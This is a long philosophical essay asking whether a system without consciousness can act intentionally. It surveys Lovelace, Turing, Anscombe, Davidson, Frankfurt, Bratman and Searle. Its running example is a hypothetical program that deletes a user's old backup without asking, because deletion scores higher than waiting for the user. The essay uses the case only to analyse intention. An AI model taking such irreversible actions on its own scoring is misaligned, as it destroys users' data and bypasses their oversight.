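# Can a system without consciousness act intentionally? The objection that machines only execute computations

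## The objection and what it assumes

An intentional action is something an agent does on purpose or for a reason. A woman who raises her arm to hail a taxi acts intentionally, but a sleeper whose arm twitches when someone tickles him does not. Philosophers of action have argued for about seventy years over what makes the difference, mostly with human beings in mind. The question now comes up about software too, because engineers build programs that delete files, send messages and buy things without a person approving each step, and people readily say that such a program chose or meant to do something.

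A long-standing objection holds that this way of talking is false of anything without consciousness. A system that is not conscious carries out the result of a computation, and it does nothing with intention. The philosophers Lynne Rudder Baker and John Searle built detailed versions of the objection in the early 1980s, and one strand of it goes back to 1843. In steps, it runs:

1. An act is intentional only if an intention belongs to it.
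2. An intention needs a conscious subject.
3. The machine is not conscious.
4. A computation fully accounts for the machine's act: the machine computes a result and executes it.
5. So the machine's act is not intentional.

This wording is a reconstruction that combines arguments different authors have made separately. Steps 1 to 3 already imply the conclusion, so if they are true, it makes no difference how the machine produced the act. Step 4 begins a separate argument, which reaches the conclusion only with a premise missing from the list, namely that an intention cannot be part of a computation.

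The objection contains at least two claims, and usually a third. The *missing-ingredient claim* is that intention needs consciousness, which the machine lacks. The *nothing-left-over claim* is that the computation already explains the act, so intention has no part in it. The *borrowed-purpose claim* is that any purpose in the act belongs to the people who built or instructed the machine. This last claim is implicit in the word "executes", which suggests carrying out someone else's order.

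These assumptions are independent of each other. Someone who thinks unconscious intentions are possible may still hold that a thermostat's purpose is really its manufacturer's. It is also consistent to think that a machine could acquire its own goals but deny that it intends anything until it feels something.

### Intention, intentionality and consciousness

An intention is whatever state or feature makes an act purposeful; theories differ on what that is. Intentionality is a wider notion. *Human Creativity and AI* (2025) defines it as aboutness, meaning that a mental state points to something beyond itself. A belief that it is raining has intentionality because it is about the rain, but it is not an intention.

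A road sign is about a town only because people gave it that meaning. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, as opposed to the original or intrinsic kind. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) describes an intrinsically intentional state as one that has meaning for the subject who is in it, and allows that such a state may be entirely physical. The distinction alone therefore does not rule out intrinsic intentionality in machines.

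Two meanings of "conscious" matter here, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes one to Thomas Nagel and the other to Ned Block. For Nagel (1974), a system has phenomenal consciousness when there is something it is like, from the inside, to be that system. Block (1995) distinguished this from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, reflection and the control of action, whether or not the system feels anything.

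The objection works only if "conscious" means the same thing in steps 2 and 3. It is fairly plausible that an intention must be available to guide what the agent does, but this concerns access consciousness. It is also fairly plausible, though far from settled, that present software feels nothing, but this concerns phenomenal consciousness. Together, these claims yield no conclusion about intention. The objector needs the stronger premise that intention requires felt experience, and must argue for it. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) similarly holds that free will and consciousness would be necessarily connected only if someone could show that intentional agency itself requires consciousness. Some philosophers believe it does, but the paper deliberately uses minimal definitions that leave this requirement out.

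The remaining contrast is between action and mere behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* separates the activity of a fire burning a log from the acts of ants building a nest, and both from what people do intentionally, such as going to the store. It also presents Ludwig Wittgenstein's classic question about what is special about intentional action, which is what remains when the fact that someone's arm goes up is subtracted from the fact that they raise it. Many philosophers have answered that what remains is something that causes the movement, such as a desire or an intention. Others reject the subtraction because they doubt that an action divides into a movement plus something simpler. The claim that nothing is left over in a machine's case relies on the same subtraction, so the same doubt applies to it.

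### What engineers and philosophers mean by "agent"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* starts from a very broad sense of "agent": anything that brings about a change in something else. Philosophers usually use the word much more narrowly, for a being with the capacity to act intentionally. Anyone who calls a program an agent in this narrow sense has already rejected the objection.

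When engineers call a system an agent, they mostly don't mean to claim anything about its mind. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reported on a symposium at which philosophers and computer scientists compared their vocabularies. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre of McGill University described an agent in the computing sense as a system that performs goal-directed tasks using external tools, reasoning processes and real-time information. A language-model agent fits this definition, whether or not it has a mind. It is a language model that runs in a loop, where other software carries out the model's outputs as actions and feeds the results back to it.

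*Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) defines intent as choosing, from several possible courses of action, one whose outcome satisfies certain constraints. It defines consciousness as an agent's ability to assess its own state and that of its environment, and to list alternatives. Neither technical definition mentions feeling. A route planner that checks the fuel gauge, lists four roads and picks one would count as having intent and arguably as conscious. An objector can fairly reply that these definitions change what the words mean.

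*Active Inference* (2026) follows the philosopher Donald Davidson in using a more demanding definition, on which an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions must cause the action, and the action must follow rationally from them. The dispute is then about what it takes to have a belief or a desire. Daniel Dennett's answer was the *intentional stance*, in which we explain and predict a system's behavior by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and treat the ascription as appropriate when the predictions succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency notes that, on this view, there is no obvious obstacle to intentional agency in artificial systems. Realists also require the system to have the right internal states with the right contents, and it is far from obvious whether any artificial system does.

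Jeff Sebo of New York University proposed at the symposium that people stop asking whether AI systems are "really" agents. He distinguished minimal agency, which involves goal-directed and adaptive behaviour, from intentional agency, which adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and from rational agency, which adds reflection on those beliefs and desires. The objection is about intentional agency, so an objector can consistently accept that a program has minimal agency. Nor does a program need to be able to reflect on its intentions in order to have them.

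### A program that deletes a backup

Suppose a software agent runs out of disk space before finishing a job. Finishing the job is worth 10 points. The agent lists three options, scores each by subtracting its disadvantages from its benefits, and carries out the option with the highest score.

| Option | Gain | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the old backup | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Ask the user and wait | 10 | 4 | 6 |
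| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program deletes the backup. Its procedure is simple enough that anyone can work out what would have changed the outcome. If the penalty for deletion were 5 instead of 1, deletion would score 5, below the 6 for asking, and the program would ask. So the deletion was not an accident in the sense that it would have been if a failing disk had wiped the same files. Whether the program deleted the backup *on purpose* is disputed.

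An advocate of the missing-ingredient claim can accept every number in the table. The scores are available to the part of the program that controls its actions, which is at least a rudimentary form of access, but there is nothing it is like for the program to rank a 9 above a 6. Patricia Gautrin of the Université de Montréal, as Facal reports, illustrated where this leads with David Chalmers's philosophical zombie, an imagined creature that behaves just like a person and experiences nothing. If agency requires phenomenal consciousness, even a highly sophisticated AI system may stay outside genuine moral agency. (Gautrin herself defended the view that moral decision-making does not require it.)

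The difficulty for the claim is to say what the experience would contribute. If the program had a faint feeling of preference but its arithmetic stayed the same, it would choose the same option by the same margin. Anyone who thinks the feeling would make the deletion intentional has to explain why, since it doesn't affect the choice. One possible answer is that without a subject, finishing the job matters to nobody. Xabier Barandiaran of the University of the Basque Country argued at the symposium that genuine agents are entities for whom outcomes matter, but he tied this to the way living things maintain themselves, which is a different requirement from experience.

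The claim that an intention has nothing left to contribute applies to the step from scores to deletion, because the scores and the rule together determine the deletion. Anandi Hattiangadi of Stockholm University made the related claim that large language models are sophisticated statistical systems that reproduce patterns in linguistic data, and that they have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

But one complete explanation does not exclude another. The voltages in the chip explain every step by which the program gets from 10 and 1 to 9, yet the program still subtracts, because those voltages together constitute subtracting. A defender of machine intention can likewise say that the stored result "delete the backup" is the intention, given its role in what the program does next. To block this reply, objectors have to say why no computational state could be an intention, and the most obvious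 reason is that intentions must be conscious. If they give that reason, the nothing-left-over claim depends on the missing-ingredient claim and adds little to it. The nothing-left-over claim also risks ruling out intention in human action, since the same reasoning would apply to a complete account of someone's neurons.

The borrowed-purpose claim is about where the numbers came from. The program did not decide that the job is worth 10, or that waiting for the user subtracts 4 and losing an old backup only 1. Cossette-Lefebvre argued that agency in the philosophical sense means pursuing one's own ends, whereas people assign AI systems theirs. Marion Korosec-Serfaty of the Université du Québec à Montréal used Aristotle's contrast between natural beings, which have an internal source of purpose, and artefacts, which get theirs from outside.

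Even if all of that is true, it does not follow that the deletion was unintentional. An office worker who deletes a backup because of how her manager ranked the priorities is also serving someone else's ends, and she deletes it on purpose. *Active Inference* treats such cases as a matter of degree. An action on another's behalf is not fully autonomous, because it conforms to the other's mental states. Similarly, the standard scale of driving automation, from level 0 to level 5, gradually moves the intentional decision from the driver to the car. But the comparison with the office worker is imperfect, because she took on her manager's priorities for reasons of her own, such as a salary, while the program had no reasons before someone supplied the scores.

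### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

The earliest well-known form of the objection concerned Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a general-purpose mechanical calculator that nobody had built. Babbage lectured on it in Turin in 1840, and the engineer Luigi Menabrea published an account in French two years later. Menabrea, in *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*, called the machine "not a thinking being, but simply an automaton" that follows the laws imposed on it. He added that since the engine could not guess, Babbage had to find a way of dividing numbers without the trial and error of ordinary long division.

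Ada Lovelace translated the account in 1843 and added long notes. In the last note, she warned against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers and wrote that it had no pretensions "to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She doesn't mention consciousness or intention there, but her remark is in substance the borrowed-purpose claim. She also thought the engine could take one path over another. In her worked example, a procedure for computing the Bernoulli numbers (a sequence of fractions used in analysis), the engine follows one of two courses depending on whether a certain result is zero. It therefore selects among alternatives in the same thin sense as the backup program.

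The mathematician Alan Turing's 1950 paper answered Lovelace. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* defended the idea that machines might think and proposed to test for thinking with an interrogator's written questions, but several of its replies also apply to intention. Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had no evidence of machines that could think for themselves, which does not show that none could exist. Another version of the objection holds that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing replied that no one can be certain his own original work did not grow out of what he had been taught. Sebo made much the same point in 2026 when he warned against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, who are themselves shaped by biology and upbringing.

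Turing then considered another variant of the objection, that a machine can never surprise us, and answered that machines surprised him all the time, largely because he did not calculate carefully enough what to expect. This is his weakest reply, because surprise depends on what the observer failed to foresee. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* calls the move from originating to surprising "peculiar", arguing that originality and surprise only occasionally overlap. A user may be astonished to find her backup gone, but her astonishment is not evidence of whose purpose the deletion served.

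The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson made the missing-ingredient claim in 1949. He demanded that a machine not only write a sonnet but know that it had written it, and he denied that any mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes. Turing answered that, on the extreme form of this view, one can be sure that a machine or another person thinks only by being that machine or person. He expected most people to drop the argument rather than accept this. His reply concerns how anyone could know whether something thinks, so it does not answer a philosopher who admits uncertainty about other minds but still holds that intention requires experience.

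Turing also saw in his critics the claim that nothing is left over once a process is explained mechanically. He observed that describing how a machine might do something supposedly beyond it will not make much of an impression, because people think any mechanical method is "really rather base". He compared the search for the real mind to peeling an onion, where each function that has a mechanical explanation is a skin to be removed and the last skin may have nothing in it. He called this one of his "recitations tending to produce belief" and did not present it as proof.

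Turing's best answer to Lovelace came at the end, when he discussed learning machines. *What got lost in translation* also distinguishes this reply from his argument about surprise. Turing imagined a machine that stores propositions, some of them commands, and acts automatically once it classes a command as well established. From "Teacher says 'Do your homework now'" and "Everything that teacher says is true", it infers the command and starts the homework. The machine computes a result and executes it, as in step 4 of the objection. Some of its commands would come from authority, but it might produce others itself by generalising from experience, and its teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was happening inside it. A backup program that learned its costs this way would no longer run on numbers someone had typed in, though someone would still have chosen what counted as success.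 Turing thought it strange to say that such a machine "can only do what we know how to order it to do", and he added in a footnote that Lovelace's own sentence does not contain the word "only".

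## What makes a movement an intentional act: answers from 1949 to 1987

The objection starts from the claim that an act is intentional only if an intention belongs to it. Wittgenstein's question about the raised arm encourages people to picture this intention as an item in the mind. That picture fits the views of Descartes, Hobbes and Hume, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action, held that an action is an event that comes from a desire, a volition or an act of will. If they were right, it makes sense to search a machine for the item and conclude that it is missing. But many of the philosophers who worked on the question between 1949 and 1987 doubted that machines or people contain any such item.

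### Ryle's regress

In 1949 the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle raised the best-known difficulty for the theory that an act is voluntary because a volition, or act of will, caused it. Suppose a volition causes someone to pull a trigger. If the volition is itself voluntary, the theory requires a second volition to cause it, a third to cause the second, and so on without end. If it isn't, it is hard to see how it could make pulling the trigger voluntary. Adding that the volition is conscious doesn't help, because a person can be conscious of something that merely happens to her, such as a sneeze.

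According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, defenders of volitions reply that volitions are acts in their own right, so nothing further has to make them acts. This stops the regress but assumes what needed explaining. Volitions of this kind are also supposed to have no causes, which fits badly with the common assumption that they are events in the brain.

The regress arises if someone objects that the program only compared scores before deleting the backup, with no prior act of choosing. If an engineer added a routine called "choose", the same objection would apply to that routine.

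### Anscombe's question "Why?"

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, rather than looking for an item that makes a movement intentional. In this sense of the question, an answer gives a reason for acting. The question does not apply if the person says "I did not know I was doing that", or if the movement was involuntary, like the jerk people sometimes give as they fall asleep. It still applies if the answer is "for no particular reason", though Anscombe thought there would be no intentional action if nobody ever had another answer. Lilian O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls the approach "strikingly social" because it begins from what one person can ask another.

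Anscombe's main example is a man who moves his arm up and down. Asked why at each step, he answers that he is working a pump, that he is sending water to a house, and that the water is poisoned and he wants to kill the people who live there. Each answer redescribes the same movement, and the movement is intentional under each description. In another version, the man knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. Anscombe held that this answer falls outside the range that defines intentional action. He pumps the water intentionally but does not poison anyone intentionally, although his arm moves exactly as before.

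This led Anscombe to deny that an extra feature makes an act intentional. Such a feature, present in the man as he pushes the handle, would have to make the act intentional under some descriptions and not others. But nothing about him at that moment, apart from his wider circumstances, settles which descriptions those are. She also denied that a thought with a definite content, such as "I am only doing my job", could settle this, because a man can't determine what he intends by making a little speech to himself. On her view, to call an act intentional is to place it in an order of means and ends, which need not correspond to a series of events in the person's mind.

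If she is right, the claim that the computation leaves nothing for an intention to do rests on a mistake, because it treats the intention as an additional cause alongside the computation. The order of means and ends is another description of the same event. It doesn't compete with a description of the man's muscles, just as saying that a program subtracts doesn't compete with describing the voltages in its chip.

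Anscombe did, however, hold that an agent acts intentionally only if she knows what she is doing, and knows it without observation. A woman writing on a blackboard doesn't need to read the board to find out what she is writing, though her audience does. Anscombe compared a man with a shopping list to a detective who follows him and notes down what he buys. If the purchases differ from the shopper's list, he made a mistake in the shop, but if they differ from the detective's list, the mistake is in that list. An agent's knowledge of her own action resembles the shopping list in that it sets the standard the action has to meet.

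Anscombe's definition requires knowledge but does not mention consciousness. She also accepted that people naturally attribute intentions to animals, such as a stalking cat, even though animals can't say what they intend.

The backup program easily passes part of Anscombe's test. We can say why it deleted the backup (to free space) and why it freed space (to finish the job). Its stored choice even works somewhat like the shopping list. If the disk erased the wrong file, the mistake would be in the erasing, whereas a false entry in the activity log would be a mistake in the log. But a paper list also sets a standard without intending anything. It guides the shopping because a shopper reads it and knows what he wants to buy. A follower of Anscombe could refuse to call the deletion intentional because nobody in the program knows what the program is doing. This version of the objection would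 not depend on a missing component, but it would need an account of why knowledge requires experience.

### Davidson's causes and the falling climber

When Donald Davidson published *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* in 1963, many philosophers were convinced that a reason could not be a cause. *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits him with overturning that consensus so thoroughly that people now often take the opposite view as obvious. His opponents had argued that causes and effects must be logically independent, and that wanting to signal a turn is not logically independent of signalling it intentionally. Davidson answered that logical connections hold between descriptions of events, so they don't prevent one event from causing another. For example, a sunburn is by definition caused by the sun, but the sun still causes it.

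His own account says that an agent acts for a "primary reason". Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, sets out its two parts:

1. The agent has a pro-attitude (a desire, an urge, a moral view, even an economic prejudice) towards actions with a certain property.
2. The agent believes that this action, under the description in question, has that property.

A woman flips a switch because she wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will light it. If she also alerts a burglar she didn't know about, her alerting him is the same event as her flipping the switch, but it is not intentional when described as alerting the burglar. Davidson and Anscombe agreed on this, but Anscombe rejected Davidson's requirement that the woman's desire and belief, which he called her primary reason, cause the act.

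Davidson's argument for the requirement is simple. Suppose Larry wants a haircut and a cream soda, and believes he can get both at Gus the barber's. He goes there only for the haircut. Either reason would make sense of his going, so something must distinguish the reason he acted on from the one he merely had. Davidson thought the only possible difference was that the reason he acted on caused him to go. Some opponents distinguish the two by counterfactuals instead, such as that Larry would have gone even if Gus had sold no soda, and deny that these counterfactuals depend on causes.

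This account does not mention consciousness. The agency entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that, on the resulting theory, agency is a matter of the right functional organisation and does not require the agent to deliberate consciously about her reasons. In the backup program, the 10 points for finishing the job function as a pro-attitude, and the stored information that deletion frees space functions as a belief. Together they cause the deletion. It remains open whether they are attitudes or just numbers that play a similar part. Davidson would have said that they are not attitudes, since he argued in 1982 that only a creature with linguistic competence has beliefs and desires. His argument excludes the program because it has no language, regardless of whether it feels anything, and it excludes cats for the same reason.

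Davidson also found the worst problem for his own theory. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His belief and desire caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and the deviation can also come later in the chain. In another of his examples, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death.

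The climber's case counts against a simple version of the missing-ingredient claim. The climber could be vividly aware of his wish to be rid of the other man, and the loosening of his hands would still not be intentional. So a felt desire that causes the matching movement is not enough for intention, though it may be necessary.

A deviant case is possible for the program too. Suppose it selects deletion and writes the choice to its log. The log entry fills the last free block on the disk, the system crashes, and the crash destroys the old backup before the program issues its command. The program's scores caused the loss of the file, and deletion was the option it had picked, but in a clear sense the loss was an accident. In an ordinary run, the choice leads to the command and the command to the deletion. Anyone who says that everything a program does is equally unintentional still needs some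 way to distinguish the two cases.

Causal theorists have tried many repairs. Alfred Mele proposed that the intention must be the proximate cause of the act. Others require the movement to be sensitive to new information. The climber's hands would have loosened in the same way even if the rope had turned out to be sticky, which suggests that he was not in control of them. None of these repairs has won general agreement. Di Nucci argues that philosophers should stop trying and start their account of action from control, because the examples strike people as deviant precisely where the agent has lost it.

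### The carbon copies and the current defence of Anscombe

Davidson argued against Anscombe's knowledge condition with the example of a man who presses hard as he writes, intending to make ten legible carbon copies on the sheets underneath. The man doesn't know whether he is succeeding, and isn't even confident that he is. Davidson said that if the man is succeeding, he is certainly making ten copies intentionally. On this view, an agent needs to know what he is doing under only one description that makes it intentional. The man might know, for instance, that he is writing.

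For decades philosophers took this as a refutation, but a group of them who draw on the work of Michael Thompson now dispute it. Their reply, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action, relies on the difference between doing something and having done it. A woman can be crossing the street, and know that she is, even if she never reaches the other side. In the same way, the copier may know that he is making ten copies as long as he can correct his failures. If the first attempt yields five, he makes five more. If he gets only one attempt, as in a copying contest, he may well not know that he is making ten, but the defenders say that his success is then too accidental to be intentional.

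They also have positive arguments. One is that someone doing a thing intentionally can correctly assert that she is doing it, and people can correctly assert only what they know. Another starts from long actions. A woman is still writing a letter while she cooks a snack, and this is true because she represents herself as writing it and the representation steers what she does next. Since the representation is true, and not by accident, it looks very much like knowledge.

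John Schwenkler's cistern case is harder for them to answer. A man is filling one of several cisterns. He knows some are broken but not which, and his happens to be sound. He has full control and is filling the cistern on purpose, but he could so easily have been wrong that he doesn't know he is filling it. The contest reply doesn't work here, because he doesn't succeed by a fluke of performance. Juan Piñeros Glasscock has argued more generally that people can pass from doing a thing to no longer doing it by steps too small to notice, so that at some point they are acting intentionally without knowing it. Other philosophers think these cases don't refute the condition if it is suitably read, and several have retreated to the view that the agent must *believe* she is doing the thing, or that agents *normally* know.

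The cistern example seems a good reason to doubt the strict condition. The weaker view, that agents normally know what they are doing, is easier to defend but less useful to an objector, because the objector would have to explain why the backup program can't be one of the exceptions.

It is also unclear how demanding the knowledge condition is. Sarah Paul holds that people infer what they are doing from what they intend, so quickly and automatically that they need not notice any reasoning. If she is right, a program with reliable access to its own stored choices might meet the condition without any experience. Anscombe's followers reply that inference would give an agent only the kind of knowledge an onlooker has, and would leave out what is special about knowing an action as the one performing it. It would take a further argument to show that only a being with feelings can know its actions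 in this way.

### Frankfurt's spider

In *The problem of action* (1978, reprinted 1988), Harry Frankfurt grants that actions probably have causes, like other events, but denies that a particular causal history is any part of what makes them actions. For him, it matters whether the movement is under the person's guidance while it happens. He gives the example of a driver coasting downhill who likes the car's speed and direction and never touches the controls. The car still moves under her guidance because she is ready and able to intervene.

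Frankfurt called behaviour purposive when its course would adjust to make up for interference. Being purposive doesn't by itself make behaviour an action. As Carter notes, Frankfurt counted the widening of the pupils in fading light as purposive, but the person does not guide it, so it is not something the person does.

Frankfurt also thought that philosophers had paid too much attention to people. A spider walking along the ground is active. If a boy ties strings to its legs and pulls them, the legs may move in much the same pattern, but the spider is passive. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* reconstructs his reasoning as follows. The contrast between acting and merely being moved exists in spiders, and it is the same contrast as in people. Since spiders don't have intentions or deliberate, an account of the contrast can't rely on intention, even in people. An opponent will probably deny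 that the contrast is the same and say that human action involves whatever the spider does plus something more.

Frankfurt partly agreed, since he did not think that every action is intentional in the fullest sense. The lecture notes *questions about intentional action* (2009) distinguish two things he discussed: movements that the agent guides, and actions that the agent performs self-consciously and deliberately. Spiders are capable only of the first. So only the narrower category, deliberate action, involves a notion related to consciousness. Even there, access consciousness might be enough, since the distinction does not require that the act feel like anything.

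Whether the backup program guides its deletion depends on how engineers built it. If it sends one command and moves on, it is like a man who pushes a boulder off a cliff and can't affect where it lands. If it finds the file locked, unlocks it, tries again and then checks the free space, its behaviour has the structure Frankfurt described. A language-model agent, which receives the results of its actions and can change course, has more of this structure. But the pupils of the eye have it too, and Frankfurt said little about what makes a guiding mechanism the agent's own. An objector can therefore still say that a mechanism in the program guides the deletion and that the program itself does nothing.

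The coasting driver also suggests a new form of the borrowed-purpose claim, but it fails as a general rule. If a user watches the program with her finger on a stop button and lets the deletion go ahead, the deletion may be her action because she is ready and able to intervene. But a patient whose physiotherapist lifts his arm with a loose grip could also stop the movement at any time, and it is still the physiotherapist who lifts the arm.

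### Bratman's plans

Davidson at first gave intentions no separate place because he thought a belief and a desire were enough. Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that this view leaves out much of what intentions do. A man may want clean teeth and believe he needs a dentist to get them, and still never go until he intends to. Other writers of the period, including John Searle, also restored intentions to the theory. Searle distinguished intentions formed before an action from the intention in the action itself.

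For Bratman, an intention settles a question. Someone who finds two holiday destinations equally attractive can still decide on Daytona Beach and stop deliberating, without coming to think it the better place. Her decision also leads her to reason about means, such as how long to stay and which hotel to book. This planning requires an intention that resists reconsideration, because booking the hotel would be pointless if she expected to change her mind every day. Bratman thought creatures with limited time need intentions of this kind because they can't weigh everything afresh at each moment.

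A small change to the backup program shows what such a state would add. If the penalty for deletion were 4 instead of 1, deleting and asking the user would both score 6, and the scores would no longer determine what to do. A program that broke the tie at random every minute might send the user a question, abandon it, start on the deletion and then stop to ask again. Suppose instead that the program keeps the option it has picked unless another comes to score at least 2 points more. At noon it picks deletion and schedules it for midnight. During the afternoon the penalty for deletion rises to 5, so deletion scores 5 and asking leads by 1. The program sticks with deletion and works out what it will need, perhaps permission to alter the folder. If the penalty rises to 6, asking leads by 2 and the program reconsiders.

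The revised program has a state that settles a question, resists reconsideration and prompts reasoning about means. Bratman defines intentions by this role, not by how they feel. From the 1990s, engineers built software based on his theory. The original program has no intentions in this sense, because it scores its options and acts immediately without keeping a plan. Bratman's theory therefore distinguishes the two programs, though presumably neither has any experience.

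Sergio Tenenbaum denies that plans are distinct states. He holds that Bratman's future-directed intentions are superfluous because all action takes time. On his view, someone who buys milk in the morning for an omelette is already, in a broad sense, making the omelette, and the rules for carrying on with an action cover everything that a separate plan was supposed to explain. This position is closer to that of Anscombe, who did not treat intention as something separate behind the action.

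### The agent as cause

These accounts can seem to leave out the agent. Beliefs cause movements, mechanisms correct them and plans persist, but nobody seems to do anything. In a 1986 passage reproduced in *Thomas Nagel on Free Will*, Nagel wrote that there seems to be no room for agency in a world of neural impulses, chemical reactions and muscle movements, and that adding sensations, perceptions and feelings doesn't supply it. So the nothing-left-over claim threatens human action too. The passage is also awkward for the missing-ingredient claim, because if adding feelings doesn't supply agency, then experience is not what seemed to be missing.

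O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, raises the same worry about a computer with belief-like and desire-like states, some of which its designer gave it. In a certain situation, the computer has an 80% chance of suppressing one of these designer-given desires and a 20% chance of acting on it, so the designer does not directly determine what it does. O'Brien doubts that this is enough to make the computer an intentional agent, because it is not clear that the randomness gives the computer *itself* control over the outcome.

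Some philosophers conclude that agency involves a special kind of causation, called agent causation. Roderick Chisholm argued in 1964 that the agent, as a lasting thing, causes something to happen, and that no set of events inside the agent amounts to this causing. Of all the views discussed here, agent causation gives the most support to the idea that intentional action contains an extra metaphysical element. It would explain why a complete list of the program's states seems to leave out a doer.

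The main difficulty for this view is saying what the added element explains. In 1952 C. D. Broad had already objected to the idea that a lasting thing could be a cause in this way. If a woman raises her arm at noon and the cause is simply the woman, nothing explains why her arm went up then, since she was the same woman at five to twelve. If she raised it because she had just seen a taxi, then an event, her seeing the taxi, explains the movement. Davidson complained that "the agent caused it" adds nothing to "the agent did it", and others have pointed out that it doesn't explain what the agent's control consists in.

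Agent causation isn't defined in terms of consciousness either. Its supporters could deny that the backup program has the special power, but they would have to explain how they know that people have it and programs don't. Erasmus Mayr's version makes that harder, because he tries to show that human agency is not essentially different from the way other things in nature cause changes.

Those who explain action through events reply that their account already includes the agent, since the beliefs and plans are hers. The dissertation *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* extends this kind of answer to robots. On this view, a movement is the robot's own if it comes from a part whose function is to produce behaviour that serves the robot's overall function. By this standard the program itself deletes the backup, because its scoring routine exists to get jobs finished, which is the program's overall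 function. An advocate of the borrowed-purpose claim will reply that the program has this function only because somebody wanted the jobs done.

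## Why computers were said to be unable to act: the arguments of the 1980s and their replies

If a program has its function only because someone wanted jobs done, then any apparent purpose it has may be that person's. John Searle made the best-known argument for this suspicion in 1980. A year later, Lynne Rudder Baker argued on different grounds that no computer can form an intention.

### Searle's Chinese room

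Searle, who reads no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in a story and questions about it in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes and passes them back. If the rulebook is good enough, nobody can tell his answers from a Chinese speaker's. But he understands neither the questions nor the answers, although he does everything a computer does when it runs a program. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. The symbols mean something to the people who wrote the rulebook and to those who read the answers, so the system has only derived intentionality.

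A common reply to the Chinese room argument is that the man in the room is only one part of a system, and the whole system may understand Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and would still understand no Chinese. Many critics remain unconvinced, because a man who runs a program in his head might host a second set of mental states that he has no access to.

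The argument is about understanding, but it is also relevant to intention because an intention has to be about something. If the stored choice "delete the backup" is about the backup only for the people who read the code, the program can't intend to delete it, just as a road sign can't intend to send anyone to a town.

The man in the room acts intentionally, since he copies shapes on purpose. Suppose one string of shapes states that the customer in the story did not eat his hamburger. In Anscombe's terms, the man's act is intentional under the description "copying these shapes" but not under the description "telling someone about a hamburger", even though he is fully conscious. So the room gives less support than people often assume to the claim that consciousness is the missing ingredient. If consciousness doesn't give the man the intention to tell anyone about a hamburger, adding it to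 a computer that shuffles the same symbols wouldn't obviously give the computer that intention.

Searle accepted that some machines can think, because he regarded brains as machines. He held that anything with the same causal powers as a brain could think too, and denied only that following a program confers those powers.

### The experience of acting

Searle took up action in *Intentionality* (1983), where he argued that intentions, like beliefs, have conditions of satisfaction. A belief is satisfied if things are as it represents them. An intention is satisfied if the agent performs the action it represents and the intention brings that action about. *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, a set of course notes on the book from the University of Western Ontario, explains that someone who intends to raise her arm has in mind both that she raise it and that this very intention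 cause her to do so.

Searle called an intention of this kind, formed before the act, a prior intention. People often act without one. Someone thinking about a problem may get up and pace the room on purpose without having planned to. Searle said that her action still contains an *intention in action*. McDowell (2011) illustrates how the two kinds fit together with a pedestrian who intends to cross the street when the light turns green. Once it does, her prior intention generates intentions in action, which aim at moving her legs and cause them to move. On Searle's account, the action consists of the intentions in action together with the movements. McDowell considers this philosophical theory rather than something people learn simply by learning to talk about acting intentionally.

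This let Searle answer Wittgenstein's question about what is left when we subtract the arm's going up from the raising of the arm. Searle's answer is that the intention in action is left.

Searle connected intentions in action with a distinctive experience. William James had described a patient with no feeling in his arm. While his eyes were closed, someone held the arm down and told him to raise it, and when he opened his eyes he was surprised to find that it hadn't moved. He had had the experience of raising his arm without the movement. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield produced the opposite case by stimulating patients' motor cortex during surgery. A patient's hand would move, and the patient would say that Penfield had done it.

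Searle held that the experience of acting and the intention have the same content, but that the feel of the experience isn't essential to the intention, and that people sometimes act intentionally without any experience of acting. He compared this to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond correctly to things they report not seeing. The objection requires that every intentional act involve a felt intention, and Searle, the most famous critic of machine minds, doesn't support that claim.

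Cunning (1999), in *Agency and consciousness*, instead reads Searle's work as a whole as a leading defence of the view that consciousness of what one is doing is always part of one's action. Cunning objects that agents sometimes act without any awareness of what they are doing. Such actions, if they exist, refute the view whether or not Searle held it.

Searle's later work gives the objector something to fall back on. In the early 1990s he argued that an unconscious state counts as mental only if it is the sort of state that could become conscious. A driver who changes gear while thinking about dinner could have noticed what she was doing. If nothing in the backup program could ever become conscious, it has no unconscious intentions either. The objection would then be about the kind of system that produces an act, not about what the system feels at the time. (Galen Strawson goes further in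 *Consciousness & intentionality (and terminology)*, where he holds that beings incapable of experience are never in intentional states at all.)

Searle argued that a mental state represents its object under some aspects and not others. Someone can want water without wanting H2O. He thought that no facts about her neurons or behaviour could determine which she wants, so only actual or possible consciousness could.

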